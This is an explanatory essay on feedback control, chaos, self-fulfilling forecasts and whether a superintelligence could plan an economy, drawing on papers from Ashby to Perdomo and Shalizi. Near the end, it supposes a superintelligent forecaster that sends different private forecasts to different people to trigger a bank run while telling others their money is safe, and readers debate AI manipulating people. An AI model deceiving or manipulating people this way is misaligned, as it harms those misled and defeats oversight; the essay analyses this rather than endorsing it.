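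Closed-loop control, or feedback, means repeatedly acting, measuring the result and correcting. If the controller measures x at every step and sets u to −1.2·x, it cancels everything except the latest noise. The spread then stays at 1, even after 20 million steps.

| What the controller does | Spread of x |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or follows a fixed plan | 58 after 20 steps, and growing |
| Corrects at every step | 1 |
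| Corrects at every fifth step | up to 3.4 |
| Corrects at every step, with readings 4 steps old | 3.4 |
| Corrects at every step, with readings 19 steps old | 58 |

The best controller here predicts no more than one step ahead, and its model doesn't have to be accurate. If its designer thought the factor was 1.0 and set u to −x, a fifth of each deviation would remain at the next step, and the spread would be 1.02. But the designer has to know which way a push moves the temperature. If the designer got the sign wrong, each correction would double the growth factor to 2.4. Feedback therefore replaces a long forecast of the world with a short, rough forecast of the effect of the controller's own action.

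The rover Perseverance landed on Mars this way on 18 February 2021. Much of its landing site, Jezero Crater, was dangerous, with cliffs, rocks and dunes it could not have driven out of. Before the descent, engineers could predict the landing point only to within several kilometres. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) describes how the spacecraft photographed the ground on the way down and matched landmarks in the pictures to a map made from orbit to work out where it was. It then picked the safest spot it could still reach with its fuel and steered there.

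Perseverance touched down 5 metres from the spot its onboard computer had chosen during descent, well within the required 60 metres. Shortly before landing, the engineers' best estimate of this error had been 33 metres, according to *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*. They had good reason to expect a safe landing without knowing where it would be. They could not have steered from Earth, because a radio signal takes at least 3 minutes each way and the whole descent took about seven.

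### Nudging chaos

Small differences grow in a chaotic system, which spoils forecasts but also means that a small push can eventually have a large effect. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke worked out how to use this sensitivity.

The rule x → 3.8·x·(1 − x) produces chaotic values between 0 and 1. If x is exactly 14/19, or about 0.7368, it stays there, but any small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.8 at each step. A controller can keep x near this value by changing the 3.8 by up to 0.1 in either direction. It does nothing until x comes within about 0.01 of 0.7368. If x is then 0.7468, raising the 3.8 to 3.893 for one step makes the next value 0.7361, which is much closer to 0.7368. Without that adjustment, the deviation would have grown from 0.010 to 0.018. After this first adjustment, much smaller ones are enough to hold x in place.

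A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. Ott and colleagues' method uses small nudges to hold the system in whichever pattern works best, and can switch it to another if needs change. Small nudges can't do this in a system that already repeats one stable pattern, because they change it only slightly. Ott and colleagues therefore think chaos can be a great advantage. The method doesn't require the system's equations, since an experimenter can estimate the patterns and the effect of a nudge from past measurements. Within months, experimenters had used the method to switch a real physical system between two patterns at will.

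A controller that relies on small nudges has to wait for the system to come close to the target, and the smaller the nudges, the longer the average wait. If noise knocks the system away again, the wait starts over. The controller can only choose among patterns the system already contains. It also has to act quickly, and the slower it is, the further ahead it has to predict. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes a method for systems that change as fast as anyone can measure and correct them, in which the controller calculates each nudge one or more cycles ahead.

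### Nudging the weather

From 1962 to 1981, the American Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft, but had no reliable effect. Weather control is now a serious research subject again. A Japanese programme aims to find ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

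*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) used a much simpler case, a set of three equations by Edward Lorenz whose solution loops around one of two "wings" and jumps between them at irregular times. The aim was to keep the solution in one wing. One run of the equations represented nature, and the controller received only noisy observations of it. After each observation, the controller made three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any of them jumped, the controller used the difference between a forecast that jumped and one that didn't to choose a series of tiny nudges.

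When the typical observation error was 1.4, nudges of size 0.05 kept the solution in its wing in 39 of 40 runs. Each run lasted more than 100 loops, though the controller never forecast more than about four loops ahead. Nudges of 0.02 were too weak and worked in only 2 runs, while nudges of 0.5 worked in only 21.

Forecasting still mattered, because control nearly always failed when the forecasts covered less than two and a half loops. Moving from one wing to the other takes about 2.3 loops, so shorter forecasts probably gave warning too late. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) found that looking further ahead also allows smaller nudges, since an early push has longer to grow. A controller with poor forecasts can therefore partly compensate by pushing harder.

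*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) prevented extreme events in a different toy model, even though the controller could observe only part of it. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) tested control of a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, a program used forecasts one hour ahead to decide where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. The team tried six settings, from changing almost the whole area around the storm to changing a few spots. All of them weakened the storm except the one that changed the fewest spots. Removing vapour was most effective about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre.

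In some of the successful runs, the area treated at a time could be less than 1,000 square kilometres, while an earlier proposal to weaken storms by cooling the ocean would have needed about 100,000. But the program had to cut evaporation in the treated area by roughly 25 to 50% and move to a new area as the storm changed.

Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone. The test conditions were unusually favourable. The program had observations of wind, temperature and humidity about every 10 kilometres across the storm, and it made its forecasts with the same model that produced the storm, so the forecasts used exactly the right physics. The test also doesn't show how often the method would succeed with other storms.

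*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* uses AI weather models to search for small, useful changes to the atmosphere. The effect of such a change depends on how small differences grow early on, and several of these models reproduce that growth poorly. A change that works in one of those models might therefore have a different effect in the real atmosphere.

RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) describes a general principle that Miyoshi has proposed. Forecasters already use observations to pull their model towards the real weather. A controller would do the reverse, pulling the real weather towards a chosen run of the model, such as one in which a typhoon does no damage. *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (Miyoshi, 2026) refers to controlling a system "beyond the predictability limit". That limit applies to weather that nobody is steering. A controller that keeps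 making corrections doesn't have to know where the atmosphere would have gone without them.

### How much information control needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control, stated one limit in the 1950s, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a greenhouse faces 12 kinds of weather and its heater has 3 settings. If, at any one setting, each kind of weather produces a different temperature, even the best use of the heater will leave at least 12/3 = 4 different temperatures. In bits, this is

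H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

which for equally likely kinds of weather gives log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits. A more intelligent gardener can't get below this without a heater with more settings.

Ashby's law concerns what a controller can do. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit on what it has to know:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the number of bits of uncertainty about a system that feedback can remove. ΔH_open is the most a controller could remove without observing the system, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, or how much information the controller has gained from observing it. Each bit gained adds at most one bit to the uncertainty the controller could remove without observing.

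In their simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the controller can either leave it or flip it. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because a flipped switch is still equally likely to be up or down. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can ensure the switch ends up down. If its sensor is right only 90% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up down 90% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty by the same 0.53 bits.

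A controller can also fail to use some of the information it gathers. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* calls a controller optimal when feedback improves on blind control by the full amount of information gathered. A superintelligence might come close to this optimum and might extract more information from the same sensors than people do, but its improvement over blind control couldn't exceed the amount of information it gathered.

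Touchette and Lloyd also apply their result to chaos. If differences double at every step, the controller needs at least one bit per step to stop its uncertainty from growing. In the earlier example, where deviations grow by a factor of 1.2, it needs log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits per step, which adds up to 5.3 bits over 20 steps. Without noise, forecasting x 20 steps ahead as accurately as it is known now would take the same 5.3 extra bits, but the forecaster would need them all at the start, while the controller could collect them along the way. With noise, the forecaster can't get them, because much of what will determine x hasn't happened yet.

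*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) uses similar ideas to reduce drag from turbulent air or water flowing past a wall. Forecasts of the smallest eddies fail almost immediately, but sensors and actuators at the wall can still counteract current eddies.

Besides sensors, feedback needs a controller strong enough to correct errors. If the largest possible push in the tank example were 2, a deviation of more than 10 would usually keep growing, because 20% growth would add more than the controller could remove. Readings also have to arrive quickly compared with how fast errors grow. With readings 19 steps old, the controller in the table had a spread of 58. A government that changes how schools teach reading may wait years to see the effect.

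Later actions must also be able to undo the errors. InSight's team could see that its heat probe was stuck but had no way to free it.

### Plans that avoid the unpredictable parts

The controller in Touchette and Lloyd's example can only leave the switch alone or flip it, so it can't reliably set the switch's position without looking. If it could also push the switch down from either position, it would need no information to get it down. Ashby's law has a similar exception. A thick enough wall keeps a greenhouse at nearly the same temperature in many kinds of weather, so the gardener doesn't need a separate response to each.

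Controlling an outcome doesn't always require predicting it, and this is the basis of the best reply to people who think unpredictability would greatly limit a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson argue that where chaos prevents better predictions, intelligence becomes much less useful, because plans depend on predictions. A reader of their post answered that a capable system would come up with "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Another reader used their own example of pinball. Nobody can predict the ball's path for long, but an expert keeps it where the flippers can reach it and away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

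Chess is another example. A club player can't predict a top chess program's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict that she will lose. The program can't predict all her moves either. It picks moves that leave it in a good position however she replies, and recalculates after each reply.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working. If every step has to work the first time, the plan succeeds 11% of the time. If the planner can check each step and retry it once if it fails, the chance per step rises to 96% and the plan succeeds about 66% of the time. With three tries per step, the plan succeeds 92% of the time, even though the planner is no better at predicting any single attempt.

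Good planners also choose goals that leave room for error. It would be very hard to make a particular person say a particular sentence next March, but much easier to make sure a city has enough bread that month, because millions of unpredictable breakfast choices largely average out and bakers can adjust every day. The reply is therefore strong against the claim that control is impossible wherever the details are unpredictable, but weaker against the claim that some particular outcome is out of reach, because a robust plan for that outcome may not exist.

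### One chance, no way back, or an opponent

In the ten-step plan, almost all the improvement came from retries. If each attempt used up something the planner couldn't replace, the chance of success would fall back to 11%, and the planner could raise it only by predicting better or finding a plan with fewer steps.

Sometimes a planner can replace a single risky attempt with a series of smaller corrections. Perseverance had only one chance to land, but it could take many measurements on the way down. Engineers could also test its camera system on Earth first. Changes to a planet's climate are harder to test because there is no second copy of the planet to try them on. Miyoshi and Sun note that deliberate changes to the climate, such as putting dust in the stratosphere to block sunlight, are controversial because they might have unexpected and irreversible side effects. They propose nudging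 the weather only within its natural range, and still call for extreme caution. In their toy model, small nudges in response to false alarms did no harm, but an irreversible action taken because of a false alarm would be far more harmful.

Unlike noise, an opponent can try to defeat the controller. Suppose that in the tank example a rival secretly flips a coin at each step and raises or lowers the temperature by 5. Even a perfect controller that corrects every step can't foresee the coin flips, so the spread rises from 1 to √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. The rival needs no intelligence to do this, only a coin and the ability to shift the temperature by that much. She doesn't gain control of the temperature either.

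Wolpert gives a more general reason why rivals can't both win. He shows that a device controlling a physical quantity meets his definition of an inference device, so his result about Bob and Alice also applies to control. If two such devices are independent, at most one can be guaranteed to control the other's conclusion.

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's post thinks that opponents who observe and react faster could cancel out a cleverer controller's influence, unless the controller could disable them first. The same reader points out that a controller has to stay in contact with a chaotic system to keep it on course, so if the human mind is chaotic, someone influenced by a not-too-powerful AI might recover on a nature retreat. Another reader thinks this underestimates how easy people are to manipulate, since ordinary humans manipulate each other all the time. Neither offers measurements.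 How long an influence lasts after contact ends probably depends on the person and on what they have come to believe.

Opposition also helps much less when the other side is stronger. A grandmaster does everything he can to stop a chess program from winning and still loses, whereas most games between two equally strong programs are draws.

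## Can a prediction about people survive their hearing it?

Announcing an eclipse doesn't change when it happens, but people can hear a forecast about themselves and act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route. If enough drivers follow the forecast, they jam the route and it is no longer the fastest.

A reflexive prediction is one whose announcement changes the thing predicted. Some defeat themselves, while others fulfil themselves. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by sending customers rushing to withdraw their money. If every forecast about people defeated itself, a superintelligence could never correctly tell us our future.

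### Someone determined to be unpredictable

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) considers a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she gets. If the predictor announces that she will turn her head left, she turns it right. This would hardly surprise psychologists, who could try to avoid the problem by keeping the prediction secret.

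Scriven argues that keeping a prediction secret may not protect it. Suppose someone who wants to defy the prediction has all the predictor's information and enough computing power to work out the prediction herself. If the information implied that she would turn left, she would turn right, so it can't imply a true prediction. The predictor can't fix this by switching his answer, because she can work out the switch too. Turing's program Contrary and Wolpert's rigged question depend on the same reversal. Scriven doesn't conclude that her choice has no cause, and he thinks someone could explain it exactly afterwards.

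In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that a predictor can have enough computing power to follow a person's reasoning while she has enough to copy his calculation. If she thinks for a million steps before choosing, he might need two million to follow her reasoning and reach an answer. To copy his calculation, she would need more than two million steps, but then he would need more than four million to follow hers. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that any pair of limits on their computing would give both of them enough. For any given person, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to succeed, and for any given predictor, there could be a person with enough to outwit him.

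Someone who could postpone her choice until she had finished calculating would defeat any predictor with a fixed limit on its calculation. If the predictor had no limit either, both would calculate forever unless Scriven's hidden assumption is true. Lewis and Richardson consider such endless calculation impossible even in principle.

Their reply favours a superintelligence that keeps its forecasts secret, because it would have far more computing power than the people it was forecasting. It doesn't help a system that announces its forecasts, because a person who is told she will turn left can turn right without a computer. A person can also choose at random. Scriven points out that a random choice among n options leaves the predictor one chance in n of being right. But few people care that much about being unpredictable, and hardly anyone who hears that she will probably buy bread tomorrow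 would go without it just to prove the forecast wrong.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Eleven years before Scriven's paper, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and a paper on election polls by the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast about a group can be right even though the group reacts to it. The forecaster has to work out how people would respond to each possible forecast, and then announce one that will still be right after they respond.

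Let p be the share of drivers who will take the coast road according to the forecast, and R(p) the share who take it after hearing the forecast. In an invented example,

R(p) = 0.7 − 0.3p

If the forecast is that nobody will use the road, 70% of drivers use it. If the forecast is that everyone will, only 40% do. A forecaster who announced 70% would see 49% turn up. To be right, she needs a forecast that equals the response to it:

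p = 0.7 − 0.3p, so p = 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.54

If she announces 54%, about 54% of drivers take the road.

At least one such forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that the response never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The response to a forecast of 0% can't be below 0%, and the response to a forecast of 100% can't be above 100%, so a continuous response must equal the forecast at some forecast from 0% to 100%. The 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

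The response of someone determined to defy a forecast does jump. Suppose Anna hears a forecast, p, of the probability that she will go to a party, and she goes if p is below 50% and stays home otherwise. The actual probability that she goes, R(p), is then 1 for every forecast below 50% and 0 for every other forecast, so it never equals p.

Scriven thinks elections can have a similar jump. If 52% of voters favour a candidate, but 4% of all voters will desert him when a poll predicts he will win, he gets 48% after any forecast above 50% and 52% after any other, so the pollster cannot announce a correct figure.

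Outcomes can also jump as the forecast changes when an institution acts at a threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. Suppose a school helps every pupil with a forecast below 60%, and one pupil has a 55% chance of graduating without help and a 65% chance with it. If her forecast is 55%, the school helps her and her chance rises to 65%, but if her forecast is 65%, she gets no help and her chance stays at 55%.

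Perdomo's solution is to randomise the forecasts. Across many pupils like her, a program could forecast slightly under 60% for a random half and slightly over 60% for the rest. Half of them would get help, and on average 60% would graduate, so the forecasts would be calibrated. He proves that a program can learn to make calibrated forecasts from past responses, however sharply those responses jump, as long as people keep responding to forecasts in the same way.

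The same method works on Anna, but it isn't much use. The program would announce just under 50% half the time and 50% the rest of the time, and she would go to half the parties. The forecasts would be calibrated but no more accurate than always forecasting 50%.

### Learning how people will respond

All this requires the forecaster to know or learn R. Records of what drivers did before anyone published a forecast don't show how they will react to one, because publishing is an intervention. Palacio-Vera adds that the forecaster must know how far people will believe her. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses forecasts that guide a policymaker. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, she can fully correct for the reaction, but if she is unsure, her best forecast is generally biased. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically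 correct public forecast may not exist, even in a well-behaved model of an economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

In elections, even the direction of voters' response to a prediction is uncertain. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* describes a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it, which is called the bandwagon effect. It found no sign of the underdog effect, in which voters rally to a losing party. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings differ on the strength of both effects.

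### Choosing which forecast comes true

Sometimes more than one forecast would be right. Imagine a bank with enough cash to repay 30% of its customers. Whatever happens this week, 5% of them will withdraw their money and another 5% will leave it there. The remaining 90% will withdraw if they expect more than 30% to do so. If the customers believe the forecaster, a forecast that 5% will withdraw is correct, and so is a forecast that 95% will.

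Here the forecaster's public prediction determines whether the bank survives. Before she makes it, there may be no evidence from which anyone could infer the outcome, because it depends on what the customers come to expect of one another. Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public forecast can exist even though a correct private one does not, if everyone fully believes the forecaster and does what they expect others to do.

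Forecasting has become a form of control. The forecaster can pick the outcome without using force or lying, and her forecast comes true whichever one she picks. She has less freedom on the coast road. To get 60% of drivers to use it, she would have to falsely predict that 33% would, and drivers might eventually stop believing her.

A strong bandwagon effect would give a pollster similar power in a close election. If voters were evenly split and 2% of all voters would switch to whichever candidate the poll favoured, a forecast of 52% for either candidate would come true. Financial models can influence markets too. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research on the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price). According to that research, the model "made itself true"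 by changing how traders behaved.

### A stable forecast can be a bad one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines machine-learning forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. When such a model becomes inaccurate, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. In the coast road example, a forecaster who announced 70% would see 49%. If she kept announcing the latest result as her next forecast, she would then see 55%, then 53%, and soon settle near 54%. Retraining doesn't always produce a stable forecast. If R(p) were 1 − p, she would alternate between 70% and 30% forever, although a forecast of 50% would be right.

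A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would leave it unchanged. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and ℓ for the error of its forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- **Stable:** θ* gives the lowest average ℓ on the data from D(θ*), compared with other settings tested on those same data.
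- **Optimal:** θ* gives the lowest average ℓ when each setting is tested on the data that would result from using that setting.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes heads come up 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% is too high, since heads then come up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin easier to predict.

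Perdomo gives a more extreme case. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Calibrated forecasts stay near 50% and have an error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% makes the event happen only 1% of the time, while always forecasting 100% makes it happen 99% of the time, and both have an error of 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that repeated retraining can also end at the settings with the largest error.

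Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. If an AI system's forecasts also affect what happens, training it only for accuracy can reward it for making people more predictable, whether or not that leaves them better off.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital uses a model to predict who will live at least six months, and treats only those with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

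Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months under the old policy of treating everyone. Under the new policy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, and a hospital that checked only that separation would think it had succeeded. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that such harm doesn't require extreme treatment effects. They also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because using it changed no outcomes.

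Much of the evidence so far comes from theory and simulation, so it is hard to say how strongly current AI forecasters change what people do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes ways to reach a stable model, including retraining more cautiously, and warns that some of them may increase bias. Ordinary records of forecasts and outcomes can't show the size of forecasters' influence on people. As Perdomo notes, someone who saw only those records might mistake a model that shapes events for one that is just very good at predicting them.

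*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting the effect by intervening. For instance, a hospital could show doctors the model's forecasts for a random half of patients and compare how the two halves fared.

### If the forecaster is a superintelligence

A superintelligence that published its forecasts could often allow for people's reactions, but it would have to learn how people react. Publishing a forecast, watching the response and adjusting would help. However, the system's success might change the response. People who ignored it when it was new might follow it closely after ten years of accurate forecasts, and the data from those ten years wouldn't show how they would react then.

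If several forecasts would each fulfil themselves, the system could announce all of them. For example, it could announce that either 5% or 95% of the bank's customers will withdraw their money, depending on how many withdrawals they expect. This would be more honest than announcing only one, but it might still start a bank run.

People can react to a hidden forecast once someone acts on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may become more careful and prove the agent wrong. Because using secret information may reveal it, Scriven advises a predictor to save it until there is a very large gain to be made. A superintelligence that followed this advice could look no better than other forecasters until it used its information for such a gain.

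The system could also send different forecasts to different people. To start a run on the bank in the example, it would only have to convince a third of the customers who are waiting to see what others do. Together with the 5% who withdraw anyway, they would make up 35% of all customers, more than the bank could repay. It could tell everyone else that their money was safe. Anyone can check a public forecast against what happens, but the customers would have to compare their messages to discover this deception.

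## Could a superintelligent system plan a society's future?

A forecaster who can choose which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to announce has a little control over the future. Planning a whole society's future would take much more control, and people who write about AI disagree about how much a superintelligence could or should plan.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a superintelligence that would do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then he really wants box B. The system would work out what everyone would want after learning more and growing up together, and would act where those wishes agreed.

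In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or a superintelligent machine. The definition does not specify how closely that agency would manage people's lives.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might help poor countries today match or beat the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late 20th century. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), predict that powerful AI will move many economic decisions from local managers to headquarters.

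Planning a society's future could mean scripting individual lives, down to each person's job and marriage, allocating an economy's resources, or only setting the rules within which people make their own choices. None of these writers proposes scripting lives. Yudkowsky thinks a world run on humanity's extrapolated wishes should have a few background rules and "not optimize every detail of individual lives", though he calls such ideas guesses. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. Amodei is "somewhat skeptical" that an AI could plan an economy, and doubts that governments will or should hand economic policy over to one.

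Amodei also lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He points out that particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little data to choose between them, and superintelligent physicists might not do much better until they had a bigger accelerator. Missing data is also the problem with the rock under InSight. But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by getting the accelerator built sooner.

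### Prices without a market

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan an economy efficiently. Suppose a railway has to get past a hill. A tunnel would take more engineers and explosives, while a detour would take more steel and land. In a market economy, the builder can add up the cost of each. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices, and the planner has no common unit for comparing the detour's extra steel with the tunnel's extra hours of engineering.

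The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich offered one answer, linear programming. The anarchist think tank C4SS recounts that he developed it in 1939 after being assigned to plan plywood production. The method finds the plan that produces the most valuable output from the available inputs, and it also gives each input a price.

Imagine a workshop with 100 kilograms of wool and 90 hours of labour. A coat takes 2 kilograms and 3 hours, and a blanket takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour. The planner values a coat at 8 points and a blanket at 4. If c is the number of coats and b the number of blankets, the planner has to

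maximise 8c + 4b, subject to

2c + 2b ≤ 100 (wool)

3c + b ≤ 90 (labour)

The best plan is 20 coats and 30 blankets, worth 280 points. One more hour of labour would add 2 points to that total, and one more kilogram of wool would add 1. These values, called shadow prices, let the planner compare wool with labour even though nobody has traded either. If a new technique saved an hour of labour but used 3 more kilograms of wool, the planner should reject it, because it would gain 2 points and lose 3.

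A defence of Mises on Liberty Classroom, a libertarian teaching site, says linear programming does nothing to solve his problem because a planner still can't add machines to labour hours. The workshop example shows that this is wrong, provided the planner knows how much a coat and a blanket are worth. But linear programming can't supply those values, the 8 and the 4. In a market, they come from what customers are willing to pay.

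In the 1930s Oskar Lange suggested that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. This method relies on feedback, so it doesn't require a forecast of the whole economy. It works less well for a steel mill that will take years to build and then run for decades, because today's shortages are weak evidence of the demand for steel in 20 years. Private investors don't know that demand either, but they disagree about it, and those who guess wrong lose their own money. A superintelligence might guess better than they do, though AI forecasts over such long periods are still untested.

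### Knowledge on the spot

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for doubting central planning. He thought the planner's main difficulty was getting the data, because it is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, knows which boats are about to leave half empty. People also can't put some of what they know into words, such as how dough feels when it is ready for the oven.

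Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without learning why. Hayek concluded that the data for a whole society can never be "given" to a single mind.

Hayek's argument resembles the one about Mars, because a planner's intelligence can't make up for missing data. But asking a shipping agent about her boats, or counting containers with a sensor, is much easier than drilling 15 kilometres into Mars.

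Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is removing the obstacle Hayek described, because it can digitise old records, learn unspoken skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns that no human has noticed. A shopkeeper may once have known her customers' favourite ice cream better than a distant executive did, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales data.

They support the argument with a model of a company that has a headquarters and several local managers, such as the managers of its cafés. If only a manager can know what her neighbourhood likes, she should own the café, because she will then have more reason to learn. If headquarters can acquire her knowledge, central ownership is better whenever

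λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is how many headquarters can keep track of. λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort achieves when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of the uncoordinated benefit that she could get on her own. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ would have to be above 2.4 if headquarters could follow only 50 cafés. If AI let it follow all 100, a λ of just over 1.2 would be enough.

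The model assumes that AI can transfer local knowledge to headquarters, so it isn't evidence that AI will. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their evidence from business history. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to give away samples. They also cite research showing that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007.

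These companies planned a lot centrally, but inside a market. Walmart knows what its customers want because they can shop elsewhere, and it knows what a lorry is worth because other companies want lorries too. A planner of the whole economy would have to replace those sources of information. Goldfarb's published response, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, raises "quibbles" with the leap from the model to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. It adds that headquarters also has unspoken knowledge. If AI gave a café owner the skills of a chain's marketing and supply departments, she might no longer need the chain.

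Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions may stay local, because machines trained on past data do badly in rare situations, some people have unusual tastes, and a distant controller may react too slowly. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

People may also give a planner bad data on purpose. The statistician Shalizi (2012) notes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that they lie about what they have and can make, and he knows of no good mathematical remedy. A factory manager who admits he could produce more may get a higher target next year. Said (2016), in *Optimizing things in the USSR*, mentions a researcher on Soviet planning who complained that cleaning data took 90% of his time. A superintelligence could catch some lies by checking a factory's figures against its electricity use, but managers would still have a reason to lie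 wherever it couldn't check.

Even an honest and well-informed system might gradually run out of human knowledge to collect. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who can either learn for themselves or follow an AI's advice. People who study their own problems usually also learn something general, which adds to what everyone knows (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). If the advice is accurate enough, people may stop studying, and in the model general knowledge can eventually disappear. People can therefore be better off with somewhat less accurate advice. This result is theoretical. It matters less if the AI can replace human learning with its own research, though a planner would have trouble replacing what a baker learns by running her own bakery.

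### A thousand years for one plan

Suppose the planner somehow had all the data. It would still have to calculate the plan. The best guarantee Shalizi could find for the number of steps in linear programming grows in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of constraints, and ε is how far the answer may fall short of the best plan. If m and n grow together, the time grows as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

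The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million products. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounds down to one second. But a winter coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two products. With a thousand locations, the plan would have to set 12 billion quantities, and computing it would take about a thousand years.

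Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps. Allowing an error of one part in a thousand instead of one part in a million only halves the computing time, because the time depends on the logarithm of the error. Calculating only the prices and leaving people to trade is no easier, as far as anyone knows.

Newer hardware helps more. The largest supercomputers now do over a billion billion operations per second, roughly ten million times as many as a good desktop did in 2012. If one of them could divide the work perfectly among its processors, the thousand years would shrink to under an hour. But in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi warns that such a problem is hard to divide among many processors unless it splits into nearly separate parts. An economy doesn't split up that easily, because almost every industry competes for the same workers.

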